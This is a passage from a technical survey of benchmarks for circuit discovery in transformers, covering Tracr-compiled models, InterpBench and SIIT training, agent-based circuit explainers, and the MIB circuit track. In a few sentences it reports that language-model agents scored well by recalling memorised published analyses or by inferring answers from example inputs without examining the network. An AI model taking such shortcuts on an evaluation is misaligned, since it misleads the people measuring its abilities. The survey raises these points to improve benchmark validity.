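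Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of a circuit's components and only had to explain what each one does. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, decode intermediate states into likely words, and write its own test prompts. In each round it analysed the last results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. Afterwards it grouped the components by function. GPT-5 then matched the explanations to those in six published analyses, whose circuits ranged from eight heads in GPT-2 small to 64 heads in LLaMA-7B. One of the six was the indirect-object circuit, in an 18-head version, which is its size without its eight backup heads.

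The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, though it usually did not match them perfectly. Haklay and colleagues also gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass, with no chance to test anything. This much simpler system did about as well as the agent, which averaged 14 tool calls per component but gained no consistent advantage from them. Either the extra experiments added little, or the grade does not measure what they add.

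Some disagreements came from errors in the answer key, and in those cases an agent loses marks for an accurate report. The published analysis of Pythia-160M labels one head a previous-token head. The agent's experiments did not consistently support that label, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary text samples and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the LLaMA-7B circuit, several heads in a large group did not consistently match the published description.

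The more serious problem is that the answers are public. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could infer others from superficial cues rather than from experiments. Unlike an algorithm such as ACDC, a language model has very likely been trained on the paper by Wang and colleagues, and later models will have been trained on more of this literature. A good grade on a famous circuit is therefore weak evidence that an agent could analyse an unfamiliar one.

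Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human explanations. It checks whether components can replace one another inside the model, as two heads should if a description assigns them the same function. Haklay and colleagues offer it as a first step and do not expect it to solve every problem they found.

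## Tracr: transformers compiled from a written program

Answer keys found by hand contain errors because researchers have to infer the mechanism from a trained network. The alternative is to choose a mechanism first and build a network that has it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this. It takes a short program and computes the weights of a transformer that carries it out, without any training. Anyone who has the program therefore knows the transformer's mechanism.

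### A programming language for transformers

The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. RASP has two built-in variables, `tokens` and `indices`. For the input "hello", `tokens` holds the letters h, e, l, l, o and `indices` holds the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

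RASP has two kinds of operation, which match the two kinds of layer in a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. For example, `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 on a five-token input. `select` and `aggregate` together move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition. `aggregate` then gives each position the average of some variable over the positions marked for it.

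The main example of Lindner and colleagues is `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input x, a, c, x the variables take these values:

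| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| positions selected | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

### From program to weights

Tracr first represents the program as a graph with a node for each operation. It works out which values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It then translates each operation separately into an MLP block or an attention head, assigns these to layers in an order that respects their dependencies, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

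An MLP block that works on categories, such as tokens, becomes a lookup table. In an attention head, a selected pair of positions gets a score of 100 by default and an unselected pair gets 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, dividing the attention almost equally among the selected positions and leaving practically none for the others. Because a head must always attend to something, every input starts with an extra beginning-of-sequence token that the head can attend to when no other position is selected.

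The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: the token and the position, each coded as a single 1 among zeros, and a constant 1. The other two dimensions are `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which start out empty. The model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP block:

1. The first attention head does nothing. The program needs `is_x` before it can average anything, but the architecture has to start with attention.
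2. The first MLP block looks at the token dimensions and writes `is_x`.
3. The second attention head uses the position dimensions to find the current and earlier positions, averages `is_x` over them, and writes the result to `frac_prevs`.
4. The second MLP block does nothing.

The output is whatever the `frac_prevs` dimension then holds.

An edge is in the true circuit if it carries a variable from the component that writes it to a component that uses it. The first MLP block uses the tokens, so the edge from the input to that block is true. The second head uses positions for its query and key, which gives two more edges from the input, and `is_x` for its value, which gives an edge from the first MLP block. The last true edge runs from the second head to the output. Every other edge is false, including all edges to and from the two idle components. The exact count depends on how finely one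 draws the graph. Conmy and colleagues list 10 edges for this model, and 15 for a three-layer compiled model that reverses a list.

### How discovery methods score

Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation, but with counterfactual activations its AUROC was 0.679 on `frac_prevs` and 0.200 on list reversal. Subnetwork probing also did much better with zero ablation, scoring 0.829 and 0.801 on the two tasks, compared with 0.525 and 0.193 with counterfactual activations.

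A score of 0.200 is not necessarily worse than random guessing, because Conmy and colleagues took a pessimistic approach and joined the points of their curves with steps instead of sloping lines. On such a curve, a method scores exactly 0.2 if it finds a fifth of the true edges without any false ones and can only get the rest by accepting the whole graph.

Miller and colleagues traced the difference between the two ablations to edges such as the one from the input to the second head in `frac_prevs`. The head uses that edge only for the position of each token, and positions are the same in every input. Replacing the edge's activation with its value on another input changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros destroys the attention pattern, so the edge belongs in the answer key under zero ablation but not under resampling. Miller and colleagues got their perfect scores by matching the key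 to the ablation and by adapting the two node-based methods to work on edges. However, Conmy and colleagues had noticed the problem with positions and gave their counterfactual inputs random position embeddings. That should have made the edge matter under resampling too, so Miller and colleagues' explanation may not account for all of the low scores.

So even a compiled model has no single correct circuit until someone decides whether tracking positions is part of the task. But the disagreement is limited to a few identifiable edges, and the program specifies what each one carries, which nobody can determine for the disputed heads in GPT-2 small.

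Edge Pruning also recovers both circuits perfectly, as Bhaskar and colleagues report.

### Why a perfect score means little

Conmy and colleagues found that with zero ablation ACDC returned the right circuit at any threshold above zero. The threshold hardly matters in a compiled model because the unused edges have no effect. Choosing one is among the hardest parts of the problem in a trained network, where thousands of edges have small effects and the method has to decide which to keep.

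A compiled model's weights are also unusual. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations. Compiled models also lack superposition, the overlap of features that appears to let trained networks store more features than they have dimensions. In `frac_prevs`, every variable has its own dimensions, so one can follow the computation from the residual stream alone.

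On the `frac_prevs` task, Gupta and colleagues found a KL divergence of 6.87 between the weight histograms of the compiled model and an ordinarily trained one. The divergence from the trained model was 0.16 for their semi-synthetic model, which they designed to have more realistic weights. They also ran ACDC at a range of thresholds on compiled and trained models for five tasks, ablated the nodes it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. The correlation between the compiled and trained models' accuracies was only 0.57, so ACDC's behaviour on a compiled model weakly predicts its behaviour on a trained model, even when both do the same task.

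### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They used a single matrix $W$ that maps the original $D$ dimensions to a smaller number $d$. Every layer writes to the residual stream through $W$ and reads from it through the transpose of $W$. All other weights stay frozen, and gradient descent trains $W$ to minimise

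$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $f(x)$ and $h_i(x)$ are the final output and the output of layer $i$ in the compiled model, and the versions with hats belong to the compressed one. The first term keeps the answers right and the second is meant to keep the mechanism the same.

The `frac_prevs` model did the task about as accurately after compression from 14 dimensions to 6. At 8 dimensions, the compression had dropped the tokens a, b and c, which the program never uses, and had produced superposition by storing the positions in overlapping directions.

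Compression can also change the mechanism. Lindner and colleagues compressed a model that sorts numbers. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). The compiled model stores each number's target position as a 1 in one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seems to use the value along a single dimension instead. The model was compiled so that the program would describe it exactly, but as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, this is no longer true after compression.

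Compression does little about the idle components either. Gupta and colleagues note that because the layer weights are frozen, components that were entirely zero before compression stay zero afterwards. A discovery method can reject them as easily as before.

### TracrBench

A benchmark needs more than two compiled models, but RASP programs are hard to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs, each with its compiled transformer. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43.

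The researchers had hoped that language models would write the programs. A program counted as correct if it ran, matched the outputs of a Python version on 1,000 inputs, passed Tracr's validator, and compiled into a transformer that also matched on those inputs. GPT-4-turbo, given 20 worked examples in the prompt and five attempts at each task, solved 57 of 101. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Its successes were mostly short programs, and people had to write many of the others. These figures describe models from the first half of 2024 and are now only of historical interest.

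Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend their models for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because a method tuned to such sparse weights might not work on other models. They also argue that any method that can interpret trained transformers should be able to interpret compiled ones, so failing on a compiled model would be strong evidence against a method. Lindner and colleagues call compiled models a "minimum bar", but acknowledge that a method might fail on them because it depends on some property that only trained models have.

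Their caution seems right, at least for methods that use gradients. When a compiled head selects exactly one token, that token's score is so far above the others that a small change to the query or key makes practically no difference to the attention. EAP fails when the gradient is this close to zero, so it could miss the edges into the query and key even if patching them would make the head attend to a different token. This failure would come from the compiler's score of 100 and might not occur in a trained model with softer attention.

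### Installing a program in a larger model

Lindner and colleagues do not expect that anyone will ever compile a full language model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) instead puts a symbolic program into one part of a trained model and proves statements about the circuit that contains it. The program replaces an attention head's query-key computation with a fixed rule that selects which tokens to attend to based on their identities and positions. The head's value and output matrices are still learned.

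The task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani proved four properties of the circuit:

- Equivalence: on every prompt in a stated list, the circuit prefers the same mark as a reference program.
- Invariance: changes to the prompt that are irrelevant to the task leave the choice the same.
- Edge necessity: for every edge there is at least one prompt on which zeroing that edge changes the choice.
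- Robustness: the choice survives any change to the final residual stream that moves each coordinate by at most $\epsilon = 0.01$.

Testing can't establish robustness, because it covers infinitely many cases, but a short proof can. Let $u_y$ and $u_t$ be the vectors that turn the final residual stream into scores for the chosen mark $y$ and the other mark $t$, and let $m$ be the gap between the two scores. Moving each coordinate of the residual stream by at most $\epsilon$ can shrink the gap by at most $\epsilon\,\|u_y - u_t\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The choice therefore stays the same whenever $m$ is larger than that. The least robust prompt could tolerate an $\epsilon$ of 0.01515.

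Somani first proved all four properties in a model with about 8,000 parameters, for quotation marks and for a similar task with brackets, on 128 inputs per task. Somani checked them with a solver, a program that either finds a counterexample to a logical statement or proves that none exists. The larger result covers 1,280 prompts, half for each quotation mark, in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Somani had changed this model's attention and MLP activation functions and removed its normalisation layers to make exact calculation possible. The circuit has three edges: from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the program head, and from the head to the output. The program's selection is fixed for each prompt, so the circuit reduces to arithmetic with exact fractions. Checking everything took 67 seconds, and the solver's search took no measurable time.

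Before building an exact circuit, Somani tried to find one through circuit discovery. A 17-edge quotation circuit was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, but a single miss refutes a claim of equivalence. The bracket circuit got all 512 right only when it included all 144 of the model's attention heads, and Somani proved nothing about brackets at this size.

The proofs apply to the circuit with everything else set to zero. In the full model, the program heads are largely dispensable. Somani had at first replaced two heads with programs. With both removed, the full model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. With the whole circuit selected at that stage removed, it did so on only 710, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. The model therefore has a second route that avoids the program heads but depends on other parts of the circuit. This route existed before Somani inserted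 the programs. Somani then trained only the weights inside the program heads, which have no effect once the heads are removed, so this training cannot have created another such route.

A model like this would provide a poor ground truth for testing discovery methods. The three-edge circuit provably does the task on those prompts, but a method that returned the route around the program heads would also have found a mechanism the network can use. A model compiled by Tracr avoids this ambiguity because the program is its only mechanism.

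## InterpBench: transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit

InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, aims to produce transformers with both a known mechanism, which ordinary training doesn't provide, and natural weights, which compiled transformers lack. Its models learn by gradient descent, with a loss that also penalises computing the answer by any route other than a circuit chosen in advance.

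### Interchange intervention training

The training method extends interchange intervention training (IIT), which comes from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021). IIT starts from a high-level model, such as a short program, and a map $\Pi$ that assigns each of the program's variables to parts of the network. An interchange intervention is another name for activation patching. It runs a model on a base input $b$, but gives the variable $V$ the value it would have on a source input $s$. IIT makes the same intervention on the program $\mathcal{M}^H$ and the network $\mathcal{M}^L$, and trains the network to match the program's output:

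$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^H, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big).$$

For example, the program `frac_prevs` first computes `is_x` and then averages it. Suppose the map assigns `is_x` to the network's first MLP block, the base input is a, c, x and the source input is x, a, x. The program outputs 0, 0, 1/3 on the base input. If `is_x` is taken from the source input instead, its values are 1, 0, 1 and the program outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3. The network has to produce this second output when it runs on the base input with its first MLP block's output taken from the source input. It can only do that reliably if the block's output carries `is_x` and later components use it.

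Training on correct answers alone does not guarantee this. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, coded as 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2,$$

and it outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. The intended program stores $x_1$ in one variable and $x_2$ in the other, and the map assigns these to $h_1$ and $h_2$. Now take the base input (0, 1) and replace $h_1$ with its value on (1, 0). Both of the program's variables are now true, so the program outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95 and outputs "false".

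There are 32 such interventions, one for each ordered pair of inputs and each variable, and the network differs from the program on six. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share on which the two match, is 81.25%. A single IIT update raised it to 100%. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the network and the program match under every such intervention. The proof covers only the parts of the network that the map includes.

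### Controlling the rest of the network

Gupta and colleagues show why the nodes outside the circuit matter with a network that should compute $3x + 2$ and has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. The circuit node could, for example, compute $3x + 2$ while the other two compute $x$ and $-x$. If the network adds up all three, the extra terms cancel and its output is always correct. It also passes every IIT test. With base input 4 and source input 10, swapping the circuit node gives 32 + 4 − 4 = 32, which matches the program's answer. But swapping the node that computes $x$ changes the output from 14 to 20. The benchmark would count this node as an error if a discovery method returned it, even though the method would be right about the network.

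Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for this case. It picks a node $V^L$ that the map does not mention, replaces its activation with the one from the source input, and still asks for the correct answer $y_b$ to the base input:

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L, b, s, V^L)\Big).$$

In the example, the network would incur a loss for answering 20 instead of 14. For every batch of input pairs, the full algorithm makes three updates:

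1. Pick a program variable at random, make the matching interventions on program and network, and move the network's output towards the program's.
2. Pick an unmapped node at random, swap its activation, and move the output towards the correct answer for the base input.
3. Run the network without any intervention and move the output towards the correct answer.

The first and third losses have a weight of 1, and the strictness loss has a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. In a test on four tasks, a strictness weight of about 0.5 worked best. Smaller weights let unmapped nodes influence the output, and larger ones made the network match the program less closely.

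Training stops when the network reaches 100% on validation inputs for both IIA and strict IIA, the share of interventions on unmapped nodes that leave the output unchanged. The 16 main models, which Gupta and colleagues used for their evaluation, all met this standard. Most of the models they added later fell slightly short. For example, one that counts how often each token occurs reached 99.92% IIA and 99.62% strict IIA.

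Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* that swapping one unmapped node at a time may leave a loophole. Two unmapped heads could both perform the circuit's computation, and a later component could discard whichever output differed, so no single swap would change the model's answer. They instead select each unmapped node with a probability of 50% and swap all the selected nodes together. They also found that the three losses could be added up and minimised in one update if the optimiser gave less weight to past gradients. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for their later models, but trained the 16 main ones with the original procedure.

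### The 86 models

Gupta and colleagues count 86 models, 85 of which come from programs compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs and the other 59 are from TracrBench. The tasks include flagging spam keywords, removing repeated tokens, and labelling words as having an odd or even number of letters. Each trained transformer has as many layers as the compiled one, which usually has one or two heads per layer, but the trained one has up to four. The map assigns each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, which leaves some heads outside the circuit. Most models took one to eight hours to train on a single GPU.

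The remaining model performs the indirect-object task. It has 6 layers with 4 heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Its circuit is a simplified version of the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, with three steps. A duplicate-token head outputs the position where a repeated name first occurred, an S-inhibition head uses this position to pass on the name to suppress, and a name mover raises the scores of all other names. The circuit has no backup or negative heads. Each step is assigned to an entire layer, so the answer key does not distinguish between heads within a layer.

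The ground-truth circuits for the other models are also coarse, because SIIT constrains whole attention heads and does not specify whether information enters through the query, the key or the value. Gupta and colleagues therefore merge these three inputs before they score a method.

The benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) looked for duplicates because they wanted to train a neural network on InterpBench's known circuits and test it on unfamiliar ones. Of the 84 program-based models they counted, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others. This is unsurprising because many TracrBench programs apply a function to each number separately. Squaring, cubing and taking the sine are different tasks, but a single MLP block can do any of them. Tan and colleagues also excluded one released model as defective.

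InterpBench then used SIIT to make new models from 30 more TracrBench programs. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. SIIT evidently does not work on every program without further tuning.

### Effects inside and outside the circuit

To check that the models use their circuits, Gupta and colleagues swapped the activation of one node at a time and recorded how often the output became wrong. In most of the 16 main models, swapping any node in the circuit made the output wrong 100% of the time, while swapping any node outside it never did. The largest effect outside a circuit was 9%, in the `frac_prevs` model. Models trained with plain IIT did much worse, and swapping nodes outside their circuits often changed the output.

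The separation is much clearer than in GPT-2 small, where swapping a node in the published indirect-object circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for other nodes, excluding the first MLP block. Some nodes outside that circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

The circuits look less clean under zero ablation. In 8 of the 16 models, zeroing at least one node outside the circuit changed some outputs. The worst case was a model that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening brackets, where zeroing the median node outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. In the spam detector, zeroing the circuit's own nodes had no effect, while zeroing a node outside the circuit changed 10% of outputs.

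Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable. At least part of the effect has a harmless explanation. The strictness loss doesn't penalize an unmapped node for adding a constant to the residual stream, because swapping in the node's value from another input changes nothing. Zeroing the node removes the constant, which later components may depend on. Such a node carries no information about the input, so it is reasonable to leave it out of the circuit.

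However, constant activations cannot explain everything. A node that always has the same activation is equal to its own average, so mean ablation should leave it unchanged. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated all the nodes outside the circuit together, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. For `frac_prevs`, where an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the original, accuracy fell to 0%. Even with a tolerance of 0.25, which is wide for a fraction between 0 and 1, 16% of the answers were wrong. The nodes outside the circuit must therefore vary between inputs, or at least between positions, and together they affect the output.

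Nodes outside the circuit matter much less one at a time, since mean-ablating any single one changed at most 9% of outputs. The loophole that Anders and Garriga-Alonso describe would explain this, but ablating many nodes at once can also disrupt a network for other reasons. Gupta and colleagues favour the second explanation, and add that numerical answers are more sensitive to small disturbances than class labels are. Swapping all the outside nodes for their values on another input would help to decide between the two explanations, but they do not report such an experiment.

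Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the models that were public in mid-2024 and found that some did not work as intended and others had memorised their answers. They considered five tasks the most robust, including `frac_prevs` and the bracket task. All five are among the eight with zero-ablation effects outside the circuit. The cleanest circuits in the benchmark may be clean largely because their tasks are trivial.

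The ground truth in InterpBench is weaker than in a compiled model, where unused components contribute nothing. In a model trained with SIIT, certain nodes carry certain variables, and replacing any other single node's activation with its activation on another input has little effect on the output. This ground truth is still much better than a circuit traced by hand.

### How realistic the models are

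SIIT weights look much more natural than compiled ones, but this comparison uses histograms from a single task, which show how often each weight value occurs but not how the weights work together.

In the ACDC test, SIIT models had a correlation of 0.80 with ordinarily trained models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. Plain IIT models reached 0.86, so strictness may slightly reduce realism, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret. They trained SIIT models specifically for this test, matching the compiled models in size. The released models have additional heads and could behave differently.

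The circuits were also harder to recover with ACDC than in compiled models. ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled version for all but five tasks.

### Five methods compared

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on the 16 main models. The table compares ACDC with each of the other four. The effect size is the probability that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's on an independently chosen one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no difference. The last column gives the median AUROC from a rerun by Tan and colleagues on 16 models, one of which was their own.

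| Method | p-value against ACDC | Effect size in ACDC's favour | Median AUROC in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | – | – | 0.979 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 | 0.975 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 | 0.855 |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 | 0.848 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 | 0.960 |

ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing, whereas tests on hand-found circuits had not settled which was better. Gupta and colleagues could not distinguish ACDC from EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), and concluded that the two are equally good. That conclusion is too strong, because a test on only 16 models could miss a real difference.

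The comparison between ACDC and edge-level probing has a p-value of 0.028 but an effect size of only 0.541. These numbers are compatible only if the test compared the methods model by model, but the paper reports using the Mann-Whitney test, which doesn't pair results that way. ACDC's lead was probably small but fairly consistent.

EAP performed worst. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the models and suggest that this comes from training until both intervention accuracies reach 100%. Gradients shrink as a network becomes very confident in the right answer. This would affect EAP most because, unlike EAP-IG, it uses only the gradient on the clean input. If this explanation is right, EAP's poor result is partly due to how the models were trained.

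In the rerun, EAP's median AUROC was 0.960, well above that of edge-level probing, which had beaten EAP on almost every comparison in the original study. Tan and colleagues used a different selection of models and their own settings, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The ranking also depended on how they computed AUROC. ACDC had the highest median when they built curves from every available threshold, while EAP-IG had the highest when they used circuits at ten fixed sizes, as MIB does in its own circuit track.

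Methods with a high AUROC also included wrong edges in their circuits and missed correct ones. In the rerun, the median true circuit contained 5.7% of the edges. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to the number of edges in the true circuit, ACDC had a median precision of 0.71 and a median recall of 0.56. EAP-IG had a median of 0.58 on both. These graphs have between 110 and 1,520 edges, and precision would probably be lower in a graph as large as GPT-2 small's.

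### The "worst-case analysis" defence

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and that each performs one algorithmic task, while a language model performs many. They defend the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on these easier cases will not find faithful circuits in a state-of-the-art language model either.

Failure on InterpBench implies failure on a language model only if nothing in InterpBench is harder than in a language model, and the small gradients may make InterpBench harder for EAP. EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks in the comparison by Syed and colleagues, but it came last on InterpBench. If training to 100% accuracy caused that result, it is weak evidence about how EAP performs on a language model, which rarely predicts the next word with such high confidence. Failure on InterpBench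 is therefore a good reason to investigate a method before deciding whether to abandon it.

Doing well on InterpBench is even weaker evidence that a method will work on a language model. Most components in a language model do something other than the task under study, and a discovery method has to distinguish them from the circuit. An InterpBench model has no other tasks, and SIIT does little to train components outside the circuit to respond to the input.

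*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that makes no interventions. It records activations and uses sparse linear regression to predict each component from earlier ones. On the 16 main models and the indirect-object model, its circuits were about as accurate as those from EAP-IG. In a language model, two components can be correlated without either affecting the other, or without either mattering to the task. InterpBench has few such misleading correlations, which may explain CircuitLasso's accuracy there. A correlational method could therefore do well on InterpBench and still fail on a larger model.

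### Several circuits in one model

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the models less artificial by training several circuits into one transformer. They wrote programs for four tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters, and confirmed that SIIT could train each of them separately. They then combined the programs, using the first token of each input to identify the task. In the combined model, the circuits have separate attention heads but share MLP blocks.

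Interchange interventions are awkward in such a model because swapping the task token between two inputs can give the bracket program a letter it has no rule for. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replace such letters with random tokens that the program can process.

The researchers hoped that sharing MLP blocks would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are common in language models. The models could then help test sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to separate such mixed signals into individual features. But the researchers did not have time to check whether the neurons were polysemantic. They also note that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, it would be unclear from the benchmark alone whether the autoencoder or SIIT was at fault.

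### AgenticInterpBench

Researchers have also used InterpBench to test language models that explain circuits. Haklay and colleagues had warned that such models may remember published analyses of famous circuits. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoid this by using InterpBench's program-based models, whose circuits nobody has discussed individually in the literature. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 84 circuits with 163 components and excludes the indirect-object task because it is so well known.

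They traced each component back to the program variable it carries, described its role in a sentence, and gave it one of five tags:

- An indicator detects whether a condition holds.
- An aggregator collects information across positions.
- A router moves information from one position to another.
- A mapper transforms a value.
- A combiner merges several values.

The agent being tested receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It has to give the tag and description for each component and then state what task the whole circuit performs. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts. These grades agreed well with those of human judges on a sample of ten tasks.

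Khan and colleagues built HyVE, an agent that studies one component at a time. It observes the component's activity, proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code for an intervention that could refute it. If the hypothesis fails, HyVE tries again, up to three times. They ran HyVE with four language models. With three of them, they also tested it on a circuit for adding three numbers that other researchers had found in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained model. Human judges graded the descriptions of that circuit's ten components.

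| Language model | Correct tags | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code runs without error | Correct on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | not tested |

The tag scores somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because 72 of the 163 components are mappers and an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and no model scored above 0.59 on them. Khan and colleagues examined a sample of the agents' work and found that the three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most failures came later, when an experiment did not test the hypothesis properly or the code crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the best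 experiments, but only about half of its code ran.

Experiments helped in this setting. Without the validation stage, the share of correctly identified tasks fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude, though it barely changed for the other two models. Haklay and colleagues had found no such advantage on published circuits, perhaps because the models could recall those circuits without running experiments.

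But an agent can also name the task without understanding the circuit, because it sees example inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model and no prescribed procedure. It identified as many tasks as HyVE. In 12 cases it only observed the network, and in four it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the network. The component descriptions are therefore better evidence of whether an agent has understood a mechanism.

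An agent's score on InterpBench may not predict how it will do on an ordinary language model. Gemini had the best description score on the benchmark, by a small margin, but the worst result on Llama-3-8B, where seven of its ten descriptions were wrong. It often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it. Several components of the Llama-3-8B circuit are redundant or only look important. Most InterpBench circuits have just one or two components, so agents rarely face either problem there.

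## The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB)

MIB tests discovery methods in both ways described so far. It uses one small semi-synthetic model to check whether a method finds the right edges, and four ordinary language models to check whether the method's circuits can do a task without the rest of the network. Mueller and colleagues presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. New methods had been appearing faster than anyone could compare them, and researchers usually tested each one on tasks, metrics and ablations chosen by its inventors. MIB standardizes these choices. It has one track for circuits and another for variables stored inside hidden vectors.

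### Tasks, models and test data

The four language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The four tasks are the indirect-object task, arithmetic, a simple multiple-choice task, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge version. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two tasks because researchers had already studied them at length, and the other two because researchers had not.

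A model that cannot do a task has no circuit for it worth finding, so MIB includes a combination of model and task only if the model answers at least 75% of the examples correctly. GPT-2 small qualifies only for the indirect-object task. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the sizes of the datasets:

| Task | Training examples | Examples in each test set | Language models scored |
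|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 10,000 | 1,000 | all four |
| Addition | 34,400 | 1,000 | Llama |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 1,000 | Llama |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| ARC, easy | 2,251 | 1,188 | Gemma, Llama |
| ARC, challenge | 1,119 | 586 | Llama |

The multiple-choice questions require no outside knowledge. In a typical one, the model is told that a box is brown and has to pick the letter that matches the box's colour from four options labelled A to D. ARC questions have the same format but also require some knowledge of science.

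Every task has a public test set that researchers can use as often as they like and a private one that they can use only by uploading circuits to an online leaderboard. The private set for the indirect-object task contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a method that has merely adapted to particular names should do worse on it.

The fixed counterfactual inputs remove one of the main reasons that results from different papers aren't comparable, and they also save a lot of work. *CircuitKIT* (Seth et al., 2026) points out that circuit discovery has largely stayed with a few standard tasks because well-formed pairs are hard to construct.

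Only the fifth model, from InterpBench, has a known ground-truth circuit. Mueller and colleagues added it because nobody knows the highest or lowest faithfulness a method could reach on an ordinary model. On the InterpBench model, they can instead compute an AUROC over edges.

### A faithfulness scale with a wrong answer at zero

On the language models, everything starts from the faithfulness of a single circuit $C$:

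$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

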